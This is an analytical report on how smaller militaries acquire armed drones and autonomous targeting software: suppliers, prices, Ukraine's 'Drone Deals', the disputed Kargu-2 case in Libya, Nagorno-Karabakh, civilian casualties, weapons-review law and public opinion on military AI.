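Ukraine and Russia write much of their own targeting software and test it in battle. Smaller militaries mostly have to get theirs from someone else. They can buy complete drones, add guidance modules and software to cheap airframes, build foreign designs at home with a partner, or bring in people who have used the technology in war. Most publicly recorded sales seem to involve drones that a person flies and aims. Smaller militaries may therefore get autonomous target selection as software for drones they already own rather than as purpose-built weapons.

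### Who sells complete drones

Turkey is now the main exporter of large armed drones. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. About 45 of those sales were Turkish, 18 Chinese and 6 American. China's drone sales peaked in 2014. Turkey had overtaken China by 2021, helped by quick delivery and good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

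Turkey has kept its lead since that count ended. *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list that the British research group Drone Wars UK updated in November 2026, covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large and reusable. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries on the list have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey, and eight more have added Turkish models to existing fleets. The table gives some of the low- and middle-income buyers, including a few for which the evidence of delivery comes from press reports or satellite images.

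| Supplier | Some buyers | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Azerbaijan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mali, Nigeria | Bayraktar TB2; the larger Akinci in Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and Mali |
| China | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan | CH series, Wing Loong |
| Israel | Serbia, Thailand | Hermes 900 (Thailand's may be unarmed) |
| Iran | Ethiopia, Sudan | Mohajer-6 |
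| Russia | Ethiopia | Orion-E, apparently Russia's first export of the type |

Ethiopia has drones from four of these five suppliers. A government with that many sellers can probably find another if one attaches unwelcome conditions.

The growth in Africa is recent. Of the 84 transfers to African countries that CNAS found between 1995 and 2023, 51 came after the start of 2020. Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) summarises a dataset from the magazine Military Africa, which lists 1,959 drones that 34 African states have bought since 1980, more than half of them since 2020. China supplied 587 of these, and China, Turkey and Israel together supplied over 60%.

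Drone sellers look less important in figures for the whole arms trade. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports data on all major weapons from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Turkey accounted for only 1.8% of the world's exports in 2021–25, although its volume had more than doubled in five years. Iran accounted for 0.3%, of which nearly three quarters went to Russia and most of the rest to Venezuela and the Houthis. A few fighter jets or warships can outweigh many drones in these totals. In sub-Saharan Africa, where states buy fewer jets and warships, Turkey supplied 11% of major weapons, compared with 12% from Russia and 22% from China.

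Loitering munitions come from a different group of sellers. Israel made the most transfers between 1995 and 2023, with 22, followed by Iran with 17, the United States with 6 and Poland with 4, according to JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*, an article on the CNAS data. Iran's customers included Tajikistan and armed groups such as Hezbollah. The order may have changed since, because *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) described Iran and Russia as increasingly competing with the established exporters.

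These datasets count aircraft, munitions and contracts. They do not record what targeting software a buyer received, and an order of circuit boards or a software download would not appear in them.

### Which exported drones can choose a target

TB2, CH-4 and Wing Loong drones normally still need a person to pick the target. Drone Wars UK treats the whole class as remote-controlled, and buyers train crews to operate them. Malaysia sent pilots and weapons operators to Turkey in 2025 to learn to use its Anka drones. Software may fly the aircraft or keep the camera on a moving truck, but no public record seems to show that a smaller military received one of these models with a mode that selects targets. This applies to most of the armed drones in the table above.

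Loitering munitions are more likely to have such a mode. Israel's Harpy is built to select its own targets, but it attacks only radars. The ICRC's proposed rules would still allow autonomous weapons to attack radars away from civilians. The CNAS count also does not show how many of Israel's 22 transfers were Harpys and how many were munitions whose operator picks the target.

Some analysts say the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, acted autonomously in Libya, but its maker, STM, says it needed a human operator. If the analysts are right, then by about 2020 a weak and divided state had a weapon that could select human targets on its own.

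Iran's basic Shahed needs no operator in flight because it flies to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. A person therefore chooses the place, but may not know who will be there when the drone arrives. Russia's more autonomous V2U appears to choose its own targets, but there is no public sign that Russia has sold it to anyone.

Advertising is a poor guide to what autonomous weapons can do. Kronshtadt advertised swarms that never seem to have reached the battlefield, while STM had to play down what its product could do after the Libyan reports. Manufacturers want to impress generals with a drone's abilities while assuring diplomats that a person controls it. The phrase "autonomous capability" suits both audiences because it may mean navigation, tracking or the choice of a target. A buyer would have to test the weapon to learn which it means, and many smaller militaries have nowhere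 to do so.

The established suppliers have sold smaller militaries many drones but, based on public evidence, appear to have sold them very little software that selects people or vehicles as targets. That evidence is weak because neither sellers nor buyers have to disclose which software modes the drones include.

### What the drones cost

The table compares prices from very different sales. The TB2 appears twice because what a contract includes changes its price so much.

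| Item | Price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance module | $50–100 | Ukrainian modules |
| Basic FPV drone | about $513 | Ukrainian army contract for 55 SL-10s, June 2026 |
| FPV drone with similar key specifications | $4,500 | Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, 2026 |
| One-way attack drone | just under $1,000, without explosives | Epsilon, Nigeria |
| Bayraktar TB2 | about $2 million | AFP's price for a set of three, divided by three |
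| Bayraktar TB2 with weapons, maintenance and training | about $16 million | Croatia's $95 million contract for six, November 2024 |

*Why Ukraine's fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper* (Laichter, 2026) gives both FPV prices. The Pentagon pays almost nine times what the Ukrainian unit paid, and a smaller military would probably pay something in between. A government adviser in Kyiv told Matlack and colleagues that a Western country could hardly match Ukraine's prices, which volunteers' unpaid labour keeps low. A country with low wages might come closer, and Epsilon's price suggests that a Nigerian company already has, though for a different kind of drone.

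Epsilon's product is one of the cheaper one-way attack drones. More capable loitering munitions cost far more, but their makers rarely publish unit prices, and contract totals usually also cover launchers, spares and training. Those extras can raise the price considerably. Croatia's TB2 contract works out at about eight times AFP's price per aircraft, and Croatia is richer and may have ordered more support than an African army would.

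At Ukrainian prices, 10,000 FPV drones would cost about $5.1 million, and guidance modules for all of them would add $0.5 million to $1 million. The total is roughly AFP's price for three TB2s. This comparison understates the cost of the small drones because it leaves out pilots, explosives and replacing every drone that flies. Even so, a government that can afford a few TB2s can also afford thousands of guided FPV drones, so money is unlikely to stop it from acquiring them.

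### Adding guidance to a cheap drone

An autonomous targeting module adds only 10 to 20% to the price of a basic Ukrainian FPV drone. An army could plausibly assemble its own drones from imported parts without a factory, and fit modules from a different supplier. Soldering one FPV drone takes up to 45 minutes, according to Matlack and colleagues, so soldering 10,000 would take at most 7,500 hours, or about four people working full time for a year. Testing, tuning and repairs would take many more hours.

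This route is also the hardest to observe because many of the parts, such as the Nvidia computers in Russia's Molniya drones, have civilian uses. A customs officer inspecting cameras and small computers cannot tell whether they will end up in crop-spraying drones or weapons, let alone whether the software will follow a target or search for one.

It is unclear how many guidance modules smaller militaries have bought. *Ukraine-made drones, navigation software primed for first exports* (Gosselin-Malo, October 2025) reported that Ukrainian navigation software was close to its first foreign sales. This software keeps a drone on course when jamming cuts off satellite signals, and it leaves the choice of target to a person. Nobody seems to have documented a low- or middle-income army buying guidance modules in bulk, though such a purchase would be easy to miss.

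The software also has to recognise the targets the buyer will face. Developers in Ukraine train theirs mainly on footage of Russian equipment, so it may recognise tanks reliably but do badly with the pickups and motorcycles that insurgents use. A buyer could collect its own footage and pay somebody to retrain the software, which takes time and some skill. Until then, the drone can hold a lock on a vehicle a pilot has marked, but it needs the pilot for everything before that.

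### Ukraine's slow opening to exports

Ukraine could become the most important supplier of this technology because it has used more of it in combat than any potential competitor except Russia. It also has a strong commercial reason to sell. Its defence industry could produce about $50 billion of equipment in 2026, but the state will buy no more than $13 billion of it, according to *Exports under special supervision* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW.

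Kyiv halted arms exports after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In February 2026 a state commission approved most of the first 40 wartime applications to export military goods and services, Davyd Aloian, a senior security official, told Reuters (2026). The government then began signing ten-year "Drone Deals", which can cover advice from Ukrainian soldiers, weapons exports, production in the partner country and projects such as cyber cooperation. By 2 July, Ukraine had signed six agreements and more than 20 other states were considering one, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Drone Deal*.

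Few of the partners are poor. The six were Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Azerbaijan, Latvia and Lithuania, according to DroneXL (2026). Estonia, Denmark and the Netherlands signed on 7 July, as Euromaidan Press (2026) reported, and Kyiv was aiming for at least seven NATO members by the end of the year, according to European Pravda's *Ukraine aims to sign drone agreements with seven NATO countries* (2026). Azerbaijan is the only middle-income country among the nine. (The defence ministry's own list for the end of June is different again. It already includes the Netherlands and leaves out Azerbaijan and the Gulf states.)

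In April, President Zelenskyy promised the Gulf partners "low-cost drones and co-production lines", according to TRT World's *Ukraine signs 'drone deal' with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and UAE, says Zelenskyy*. But DroneXL found in July that the deals did not yet include drone deliveries. Kyiv was selling radar coverage, sensor networks, ground stations and its experience of shooting down Shaheds. These help a buyer defend itself but do little to give it autonomous attack drones.

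On 1 July the government launched a fast-track procedure meant to cut the wait for an export permit from 90 days to 30. After three months it had produced no permits, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026), an interview with Aloian. Laichter explains that officials had not finished the lists of eligible countries and of products too important to export, so manufacturers did not know what they could sell or to whom. Ukraine's export control service did issue its first permit to ship finished combat drones in July, but the buyer was in the United States, according to *Kyiv Clears First Official Export of Combat Drones* (Hrazhdan, 2026).

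The charges on exports may matter as much as the delays. Ukraine's resolution sets them at 20% for finished products and 30% for components. An industry representative gave Laichter the example of a sensor that costs $120 to make in Ukraine and competes with a Chinese one at $150. If the Ukrainian company matches that price, it keeps $105 after the charge and loses money on every sale. Guidance modules would presumably count as components too. The rule therefore favours exporting whole drones over the cheap modules that smaller militaries could fit to their own drones, and it gives Chinese suppliers a price advantage.

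Ukraine's official exports are currently not a significant source of autonomous targeting for poorer states. This could change within a year if officials finish the two lists. However, OSW expects Kyiv to favour partners that support it against Russia, and many African and Asian governments have avoided taking a side.

### Building drones with a foreign partner

Turkey and Israel are further ahead than Ukraine in moving drone production to customer countries. Turkey announced a contract in May 2026 for a plant in Kazakhstan to produce Anka drones, and its earlier sale to Tunisia reportedly allowed for local assembly. A factory for assembling Israeli drones opened in Serbia in September 2026. Drone Wars UK also lists older cases of countries adapting foreign designs. Algeria modified a drone from the United Arab Emirates and manufactures it locally, and analysts suspect that Pakistan's Burraq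 is a Chinese CH-3 built under licence.

Local production does not by itself give a country autonomous targeting. Workers who assemble Turkish parts may never see the source code. Building drones locally matters more in the longer run, because engineers who build and repair a drone learn where its camera, computer and flight controls connect, and can then add their own software. Russia's own versions of the Shahed show how little control an inventor can have over a design once another country makes it.

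Ukraine tries to keep some of that control through its terms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal* explains that partners may use Ukrainian technology but do not acquire the intellectual property. They need written permission to pass the technology on, and 20% of the value of anything they make with it and sell to a third country goes to the Ukrainian budget. A partner that modernises what it has received must give Ukraine the technical documents but, according to the ministry's summary, does not have to ask permission first.

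Companies may also move without waiting for an agreement. In October 2025, 51% of Ukrainian drone manufacturers were considering moving production abroad, according to OSW, and most of those cited export restrictions as a reason. Zelenskyy has criticised firms that make interceptors in other countries "behind the state's back" and warned that they could lose government contracts. Poland is the favourite destination so far, and few of these firms seem likely to choose a low-income country. But once a company's engineers and software are outside Ukraine, the Ukrainian government has less control over who buys from it.

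### Trainers, contractors and veterans

Published designs and open-source software do not cover how to fly under jamming, get around countermeasures or fit drones into an army's existing tactics. Kempkey and colleagues call this know-how tacit knowledge and argue that people carry it out of war zones. Matlack and colleagues make a similar point about Ukraine, where soldiers, volunteers and manufacturers often find an answer to a new Russian countermeasure within weeks because, as one instructor put it, "everyone knows everyone". A foreign army can hire a few of those people, but it would need more than a few to reproduce the network.

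Large drones normally come with long training. Qatar's pilots trained for four months on the TB2, and the manufacturer promised two more years of support. But Niger received six TB2s in 2022 before it had finished training the pilots and image analysts to use them. Guidance modules require much less training. Ukrainian soldiers learn to use their autonomous features in a day or less. This makes the modules attractive to armies with few instructors, but it also gives the supplier much less time to teach soldiers when not to fire.

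Sometimes the supplier's people fly the drones as well as teach the buyer to use them. Azerbaijan used its TB2s so soon after ordering them in 2020 that Turkish contractors may have flown them. In eastern Libya, contractors probably operate the Chinese and Turkish drones at an airbase of the Libyan National Army, which is not known to have the expertise. Turkey told UN investigators in 2023 that the drones it had sent to Somalia were for its own forces there. With a satellite link, the crew can be in another country. Belgian crews at home, for instance, have flown drones based in Sicily.

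In such cases a person selects the target, but that person may answer to a foreign company or government. The buyer's rules requiring human control would not necessarily bind a contractor. A contractor's departure could also push an army towards autonomy, though no such case is on record. If a foreign crew left after a political quarrel and the army had no trained replacement, software that finds targets by itself would become much more useful to it.

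Ukraine's advisers could have the opposite effect. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine presents the country's combat experience as the basis of the Drone Deal framework, and Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify the target. Ukrainian instructors may teach that as normal practice, or they may equally teach what worked at the front, including any exceptions.

### Whether rules of use come with the drone

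Suppliers have sometimes set conditions on how buyers use their drones. In February 2015, the United States began requiring buyers of its military drones to accept "principles of proper use", according to CNAS (2017). But the United States made only about six of the 69 armed-drone sales in the later CNAS count, so few buyers would have had to accept the principles. According to Small Wars Journal, China's sales in Africa have no human-rights conditions.

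Ukraine's export conditions deal mostly with who may have the technology. The importing state must provide guarantees, and the importer, end user and any intermediary must have no Russian owners and not be under sanctions. The ministry's summary includes no requirement that a person approve an attack, although the ministry reportedly imposes one on Ukrainian soldiers. Individual contracts might include such a clause, but none has become public. Turkish, Israeli and Iranian terms are no more public, so some sellers may require more than outsiders know.

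On this evidence, a smaller military that buys a drone usually receives an instruction manual and a training course but no requirement for human control, so it has to write its own if it wants one.

### What a later update could change

A supplier can change what a drone does long after delivering it. In 2023, France's American-made Reapers received a software upgrade that allowed them to operate over French territory for the first time. The upgrade had nothing to do with targeting, but it shows that software can set the limits on a weapon already in service.

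Software updates could reduce the human role in small steps. Suppose an army buys 2,000 FPV drones with modules that lock on to a vehicle once a pilot has marked it. A year later the supplier sends software that highlights likely vehicles on the pilot's screen, and then a version that searches a set area and attacks what it finds. The maker of Ukraine's ZIR kit was already working on that last step in early 2025.

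Such an upgrade will not work on every drone. The cheapest FPV drones have no computer that can recognise objects, so they would need new parts first. A TB2 has better cameras and sends its video to a crew on the ground, so its owner has less reason to remove the crew as long as the link holds. Drones that already have guidance modules are the most likely candidates, and an army may well buy those modules just to improve its hit rate, without planning to drop human control.

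The buyer could also make the change without the supplier. Local engineers might replace the software, or an officer might switch on a mode that the seller had included but the army had never used. If the buyer complied with Ukraine's demand for documents, Kyiv would learn about the modification, but nobody else would learn about it that way. A supplier that objected could withhold further updates, which would hurt an army that faces new kinds of jamming every few months far more than one whose enemies have no jammers.

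## How smaller militaries have used drones in their own wars

Ukraine's forces handed some decisions to software because Russian jammers cut their radio links, pilots were scarce, and drones arrived in greater numbers than people could handle one by one. Few smaller militaries have faced all three problems at once. Africa Defense Forum's *Libyan Attack May Have Introduced AI-Powered Weapons to Africa's Battlefields* (2022) reported that most off-the-shelf drones in Africa still had human pilots and decision-makers in March 2022.

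The best public evidence on weapons that might select their own targets comes from Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. There is less evidence from Ethiopia, Sudan and the Sahel, and most of it concerns drones that people fly and aim.

| War | Main drones of the state concerned | Jamming they faced | Who chose the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2019–20 (Tripoli government) | TB2, Kargu-2 | Little; its own side did most of the jamming | Crews for the TB2; disputed for the Kargu-2 |
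| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 (Azerbaijan) | TB2, Harop, Orbiter 1K, SkyStriker | Little on record | Operators, according to the makers |
| Ethiopia, since 2020 | TB2, Wing Loong, Mohajer-6 | Little on record | Apparently crews |
| Sudan, since 2023 (army) | Mohajer-6 | Likely to grow; its enemy has Chinese jammers | Apparently crews |
| The Sahel (Mali and Niger) | TB2; Akinci in Mali | Apparently rare | Apparently crews |

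### What UN investigators wrote about Libya

In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, whose forces controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised government. At first Haftar's side dominated the air over most of the country. The government had a few Turkish TB2 drones, but Pantsir air-defence vehicles from the United Arab Emirates easily shot them down. Turkey signed a military agreement with the government in November 2019 and sent frigates, air-defence missiles and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the government went on the offensive, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's troops away from the capital.

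The claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people in Libya comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country. It rests mainly on two sentences in the Panel's 548-page report. In the first, the Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops and "remotely engaged" them. In the second, it wrote that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "fire, forget and find".

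The "or" in the first sentence leaves open the possibility that TB2s with human crews did most or all of the hunting. The second sentence describes only what the Kargu-2 could do, and a drone that does not need a radio link may still have one. The Panel never says whether the Kargu-2s were in autonomous or manual mode during an attack.

The Panel also does not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. It mentions "significant casualties", but in the UN text the phrase refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems. The Verge took it to mean losses among Haftar's troops, and Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints that article as a teaching case for law students. Howitzers and rocket launchers were also firing at the same forces, so even a reliable count of the dead would not show which weapon had killed them.

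The date is uncertain too, because the Panel does not date any particular strike. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) places the attack in March 2020, but the Panel gives 27 March only as the start of the offensive and 27 May as the day it identified the Kargu-2 in Libya.

The Panel was much firmer that Turkey had violated the UN arms embargo, and it listed the Kargu-2 in a table of weapons that Turkey had transferred to the government's side. The same table includes an Israeli Harpy, identified in April 2020. If somebody launched it, a weapon that finds and attacks radars on its own was used in Libya, although experts disagree about whether the Harpy counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

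It is also unclear whose soldiers operated the Kargu-2s. The Panel's table lists Turkish courses for Libyans in howitzer fire, infantry tactics, diving and abseiling, but none in flying drones. Turkish personnel may have launched the Kargu-2s themselves, or they may have trained Libyans without the Panel learning of it. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then Turkey's chief arms-procurement official, cited the Turkish armed forces' procedure for issuing the final order when he rejected the Panel's account. That procedure is relevant only if Turkish officers had some say in the strikes.

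Jamming probably did not force Tripoli to use autonomy. Tripoli's side had the powerful jammer, a Turkish system called Koral, which neutralised Haftar's combat and surveillance drones. Haftar's forces did obtain a Chinese anti-drone gun, which the Panel identified a week before the offensive, but the main danger to the government's drones had been missiles. An army that jams heavily can also disrupt its own drones, which is one possible reason to want a weapon without a radio link, but the Panel does not suggest that this happened.

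### How later accounts went beyond the report

The story reached the general press in late May 2021, more than two months after the date on the UN report. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed" and noted that nobody knew whether anyone had died. The American public broadcaster GPB also noted that the report does not explicitly mention a death. Military Africa later wrote, without such caveats, that the drone had killed a human target "without being instructed to do so". That adds a death the Panel did not report and implies that the drone disobeyed its operators, although the Panel says the weapons had been programmed to attack.

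Turkish denials went too far in the other direction and were inconsistent with each other. Unnamed Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the Kargu-2 had been in action in Libya several times. They said it flew to the target area autonomously, but operators on the ground decided on each strike. These sources described how soldiers used the drone. The chief executive of its manufacturer, STM, went further and said the drone was incapable of selecting and attacking a target unless an operator pushed a button.

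*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) compares STM's marketing of the drone before and after the UN report. Earlier material described "both autonomous and manual modes", and a 2018 video appeared to show the drone detecting a parked pick-up truck and then striking it. After the report, STM claimed autonomy only for navigation and said that an operator fully performed each strike. Bode and Watts think the company probably changed its language but not the technology.

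Even the old advertising does not prove that the Kargu-2 could hunt for people. The 2018 video advertised the drone as "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which means a person has already chosen the place to hit. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sets out two possibilities. If the drone could tell different kinds of target apart and complete an attack by itself, most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover it. If it only locked on to a target and followed it, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile.

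STM has since gone back to marketing its drones as autonomous. In 2025 it announced a version of the Kargu that homes in on radio signals. STM called it "fully autonomous", but an operator controlled the final dive in the test it described. The radio source in that test was the pilot of a hostile FPV drone, so this version can guide an attack to a person. In another announcement, STM said that drones in its swarms detect targets, divide them up and carry out coordinated attacks autonomously.

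Experts who have read the same UN paragraphs disagree about whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn, an American drone analyst, thinks the Panel "heavily implies" that it used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts that someone could use it autonomously but says we do not know that anyone did. McDonald's reading is closer to the text. The question may never be settled because, as Kallenborn observes, the drone looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

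UNIDIR expects the first users of lethal autonomous weapons to be actors willing to try unreliable technology with little concern for collateral harm, rather than the rich, cautious states that lead in developing it. The war in Libya partly supports this, since a government fighting for its capital, with a patron willing to break an embargo, fielded a largely untried weapon within months. But if operators picked the targets, as Turkey says, the case is weak evidence that such governments give up human control. UNIDIR also wrote before the reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine, where the suspected early users include Russia, a major developer.

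### Six weeks in Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions more intensively in its autumn 2020 war with Armenia than any smaller military had before. According to estimates Bode and Watts give, it owned about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all Israeli-designed, as well as its Turkish TB2 drones. It first used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers, then against artillery, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas.

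The makers of all three munitions describe a person in the loop. A Harop operator watches the video and selects the target. A SkyStriker operator also chooses the target by eye, and can call off the attack until two seconds before impact. An official at the manufacturer compared choosing the target to "dragging an icon on the screen". An Orbiter 1K operator either flies the drone or monitors its camera throughout the mission.

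Bode and Watts suggest that all three munitions may be technically able to strike without human assessment, but that their operators keep a person in the loop in practice. When the Orbiter 1K first appeared in 2015, a trade publication reported that it could scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently. The Harop can home in on radar signals. Azerbaijan reportedly flew old Antonov biplanes by remote control as bait, and when Armenian air-defence crews switched on their radars to track them, Harops followed the signals down.

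If that is right, Azerbaijan's war in Nagorno-Karabakh is the best example of a smaller military keeping human control against a hostile state when it could have dropped it. But the conditions made human control easier to keep. The war lasted six weeks, so Azerbaijan did not have to replace pilots year after year as Ukraine has. Armenia's loitering munitions achieved little, so Azerbaijani commanders did not face massed drones that left no time for human approval. Bode and Watts also do not describe jamming on a scale close to that in Ukraine. The evidence that Azerbaijan kept human control comes largely from manufacturers' brochures and interviews, because Azerbaijan has not published its rules of engagement.

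### Wars with fewer of Ukraine's pressures

Ethiopia's government built up one of Africa's most varied drone fleets while fighting Tigrayan forces and, later, militias in the Amhara region. No public account seems to describe its opponents jamming those drones on a large scale. A crew that can keep a TB2 drone overhead and watch its video for hours gains little by letting software choose targets.

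Of these wars, Sudan's is the most likely to develop conditions like Ukraine's. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have received Chinese jamming equipment, and Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved in the war, any of which could send more. Small jammers mainly threaten FPV drones near the ground, but larger systems can also disable big armed drones, as Koral did in Libya. An army that lost its Mohajer-6s to jamming might switch to cheap drones with guidance modules, or ask its patron for a jammer of its own, as the Tripoli government in effect did.

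In the Sahel, the armies have few drones at the front, and Niger at first had too few people trained to use its TB2s. Ukraine had a similar shortage early on, but it faced a much larger threat. Lyammouri and Milnes studied 245 attacks by armed groups across several countries, far fewer than the raids that led Ukraine to automate some of its interceptors. If Sahelian armies automate anything soon, it will more plausibly be defence against incoming drones than attacks on people.

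In Myanmar, the resistance, not the army, has lost drones to jamming. No one seems to have shown that the resistance has responded by letting software choose targets.

How an army makes decisions can matter as much as its equipment. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya observed that Haftar's forces had to clear every military decision at the highest level, while the government's forces, with Turkish advice, reacted faster. Such slow approval could tempt a commander to let software decide. But the government's forces gained much of their speed by planning better and trusting their own officers, neither of which requires autonomous weapons.

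### Civilians killed in strikes that people ordered

No one appears to have confirmed that a strike on a target selected by software has killed a civilian in a smaller military's war, but strikes ordered by people have killed many. In January 2022 a drone hit a camp for displaced people at Dedebit, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and killed more than 50. Fragments at the site suggested a munition that the TB2 drone carries. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone bombed a religious gathering in Tudun Biri and killed at least 85. The army admitted it had mistaken the villagers for bandits.

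At Tudun Biri, people watched the crowd from the air and misinterpreted what they saw. A rule requiring a person to approve the strike would not have prevented it, because people did approve it. Human control can stop a machine from attacking the wrong target if the person has good information and time to think, but it does not help when the intelligence is false or the commander does not care who dies.

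In April 2016, Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop had struck a bus and killed seven military volunteers. A journalist later asked whether they were the first people ever killed by a "killer robot". A Harop's operator normally selects the target by hand, but Bode and Watts say that outsiders cannot judge how much control a person had over this strike.

Better software might reduce the share of mistaken strikes and still increase the number of civilian deaths. Suppose crews carry out 50 strikes in a month and hit the wrong people in 10% of them, making five mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets the same crews carry out 200 strikes, they will make ten. Defenders of autonomy prefer to compare software with human crews strike by strike, which leaves out the increase in the number of strikes.

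Software may not halve the error rate in these wars. In Malawi, drones with AI can already distinguish people from animals, according to Africa Defense Forum, and STM's chief executive claimed a similar ability for the Kargu-2. Telling a fighter from a farmer is much harder, a problem that Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, examined in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Members of armed groups often wear civilian clothes, and a farmer may carry a rifle to defend his land, so a drone that looks for weapons could treat both as targets.

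The law forbids attacks on anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a drone could fail to identify such people among retreating soldiers. It might detect that a man has dropped his rifle but miss an internal injury, or a soldier who cannot get his weapon off. Nasu argues that a commander who knowingly sends out a drone with this defect may in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which customary international law forbids whether or not anyone is watching the drone's video.

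In Nasu's view, a commander can satisfy the law by confining the weapon to an area where no civilians are expected, even if no one approves each strike. He still holds the commander accountable for what the weapon does there. Confining a weapon this way is easier on a desert road between two armies than in the villages where most counter-insurgency takes place. The ICRC's stricter proposals would forbid autonomous attacks on people even in a desert with no civilians.

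People killed by drones that selected their own targets may also go uncounted, because investigators who couldn't recover a readable computer from the drone would probably record an ordinary drone strike by the army concerned.

### Weapons reviews and military lawyers

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether any new weapon they develop or buy would be illegal to use in some or all circumstances. Libya, Ethiopia, Sudan, Mali, Niger and Nigeria have all joined the protocol. Azerbaijan and Myanmar have not, and neither have Turkey, Israel and Iran, which supply many of the drones in these wars.

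Joining the protocol does not guarantee that a government will review its weapons. The protocol does not specify how to carry out a review or require governments to publish the result, and only a minority of members, most of them wealthy, have publicly described a regular procedure. There is no public sign that the Tripoli government reviewed the Kargu-2, which arrived illegally during a battle for the capital.

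A proper review of such a drone would need technical testing as well as legal analysis, to establish which objects its software recognises, how often it confuses them, and what it does when its link fails or a target tries to surrender. The reviewer could not rely on the seller for this information. Bode and Watts found no public technical details of the Kargu-2's target-recognition system, and its manufacturer, STM, has given contradictory descriptions of what the drone can do. A state without a test range could ask a richer ally for its results, but the ally may have tested the drone on tanks in European fields, and those results would be little help in predicting how it would respond to motorcycles in the Sahel.

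The review can also come too early, because a supplier could later update a drone to search for its own targets. The protocol does not specify whether such an update creates a new weapon. A cautious ministry would review the drone again, but a ministry with two or three lawyers might not hear about the update.

Members of the protocol must also have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. In a piloted strike, a lawyer can in principle watch the video and object. With an autonomous weapon, the lawyer's advice is useful earlier, when the commander sets the area, duration and types of target. An army with few lawyers could find this easier, since one adviser can check a set of limits before launch but cannot sit beside every pilot. This check works only if the adviser knows how the software behaves and the commander listens.

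### Press, courts and public opinion

Publicity sometimes makes an army answer for a drone strike. Journalists and local officials reported the deaths at Tudun Biri at once, and the Nigerian army acknowledged its mistake within days. Such reporting was harder in Tigray, where the government had cut communications and restricted access. Courts also need information about a strike, including who launched the drone and what they had seen. Victims will find it even harder to bring a case if the commander can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the commander.

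Publicity rarely seems to affect companies in this trade, but Bode and Watts think the global coverage of the UN report probably prompted STM to stop calling the Kargu-2 an autonomous drone. As far as anyone can tell, STM did not change the drone itself, and within a few years it was advertising autonomy again.

The most detailed recent evidence on public opinion is the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

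Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from one to seven. Three were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The other three were lethal: identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

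In every country, support was higher for the non-lethal uses and lowest for the fully autonomous lethal system. Even so, average support for that system fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the midpoint of a scale from one to seven is 4.) The question described a defensive system, so opinions of an offensive one may differ.

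People's general view of AI predicted their answers best. Each point of belief in AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support for its military uses, and each point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses overall, but it went with clearly lower support for the autonomous lethal system. The researchers expect that link to be stronger for an offensive weapon. Contrary to their expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. These people may fear falling behind an enemy who has it, and a government that wanted to drop human control could appeal to that fear.

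Of the nine countries surveyed, only China is commonly classed as developing, and it is a leading AI power, not a smaller military. The survey also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, and suppliers such as Turkey, Israel and Russia. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers, so attitudes in Kenya or Bangladesh may be broadly similar. But none of the respondents lived in places where drones regularly kill people, and that experience could push opinion either way. Villagers who have lost relatives to a piloted drone may see little value in having a human pilot, while people under attack from insurgents may want any weapon that works.

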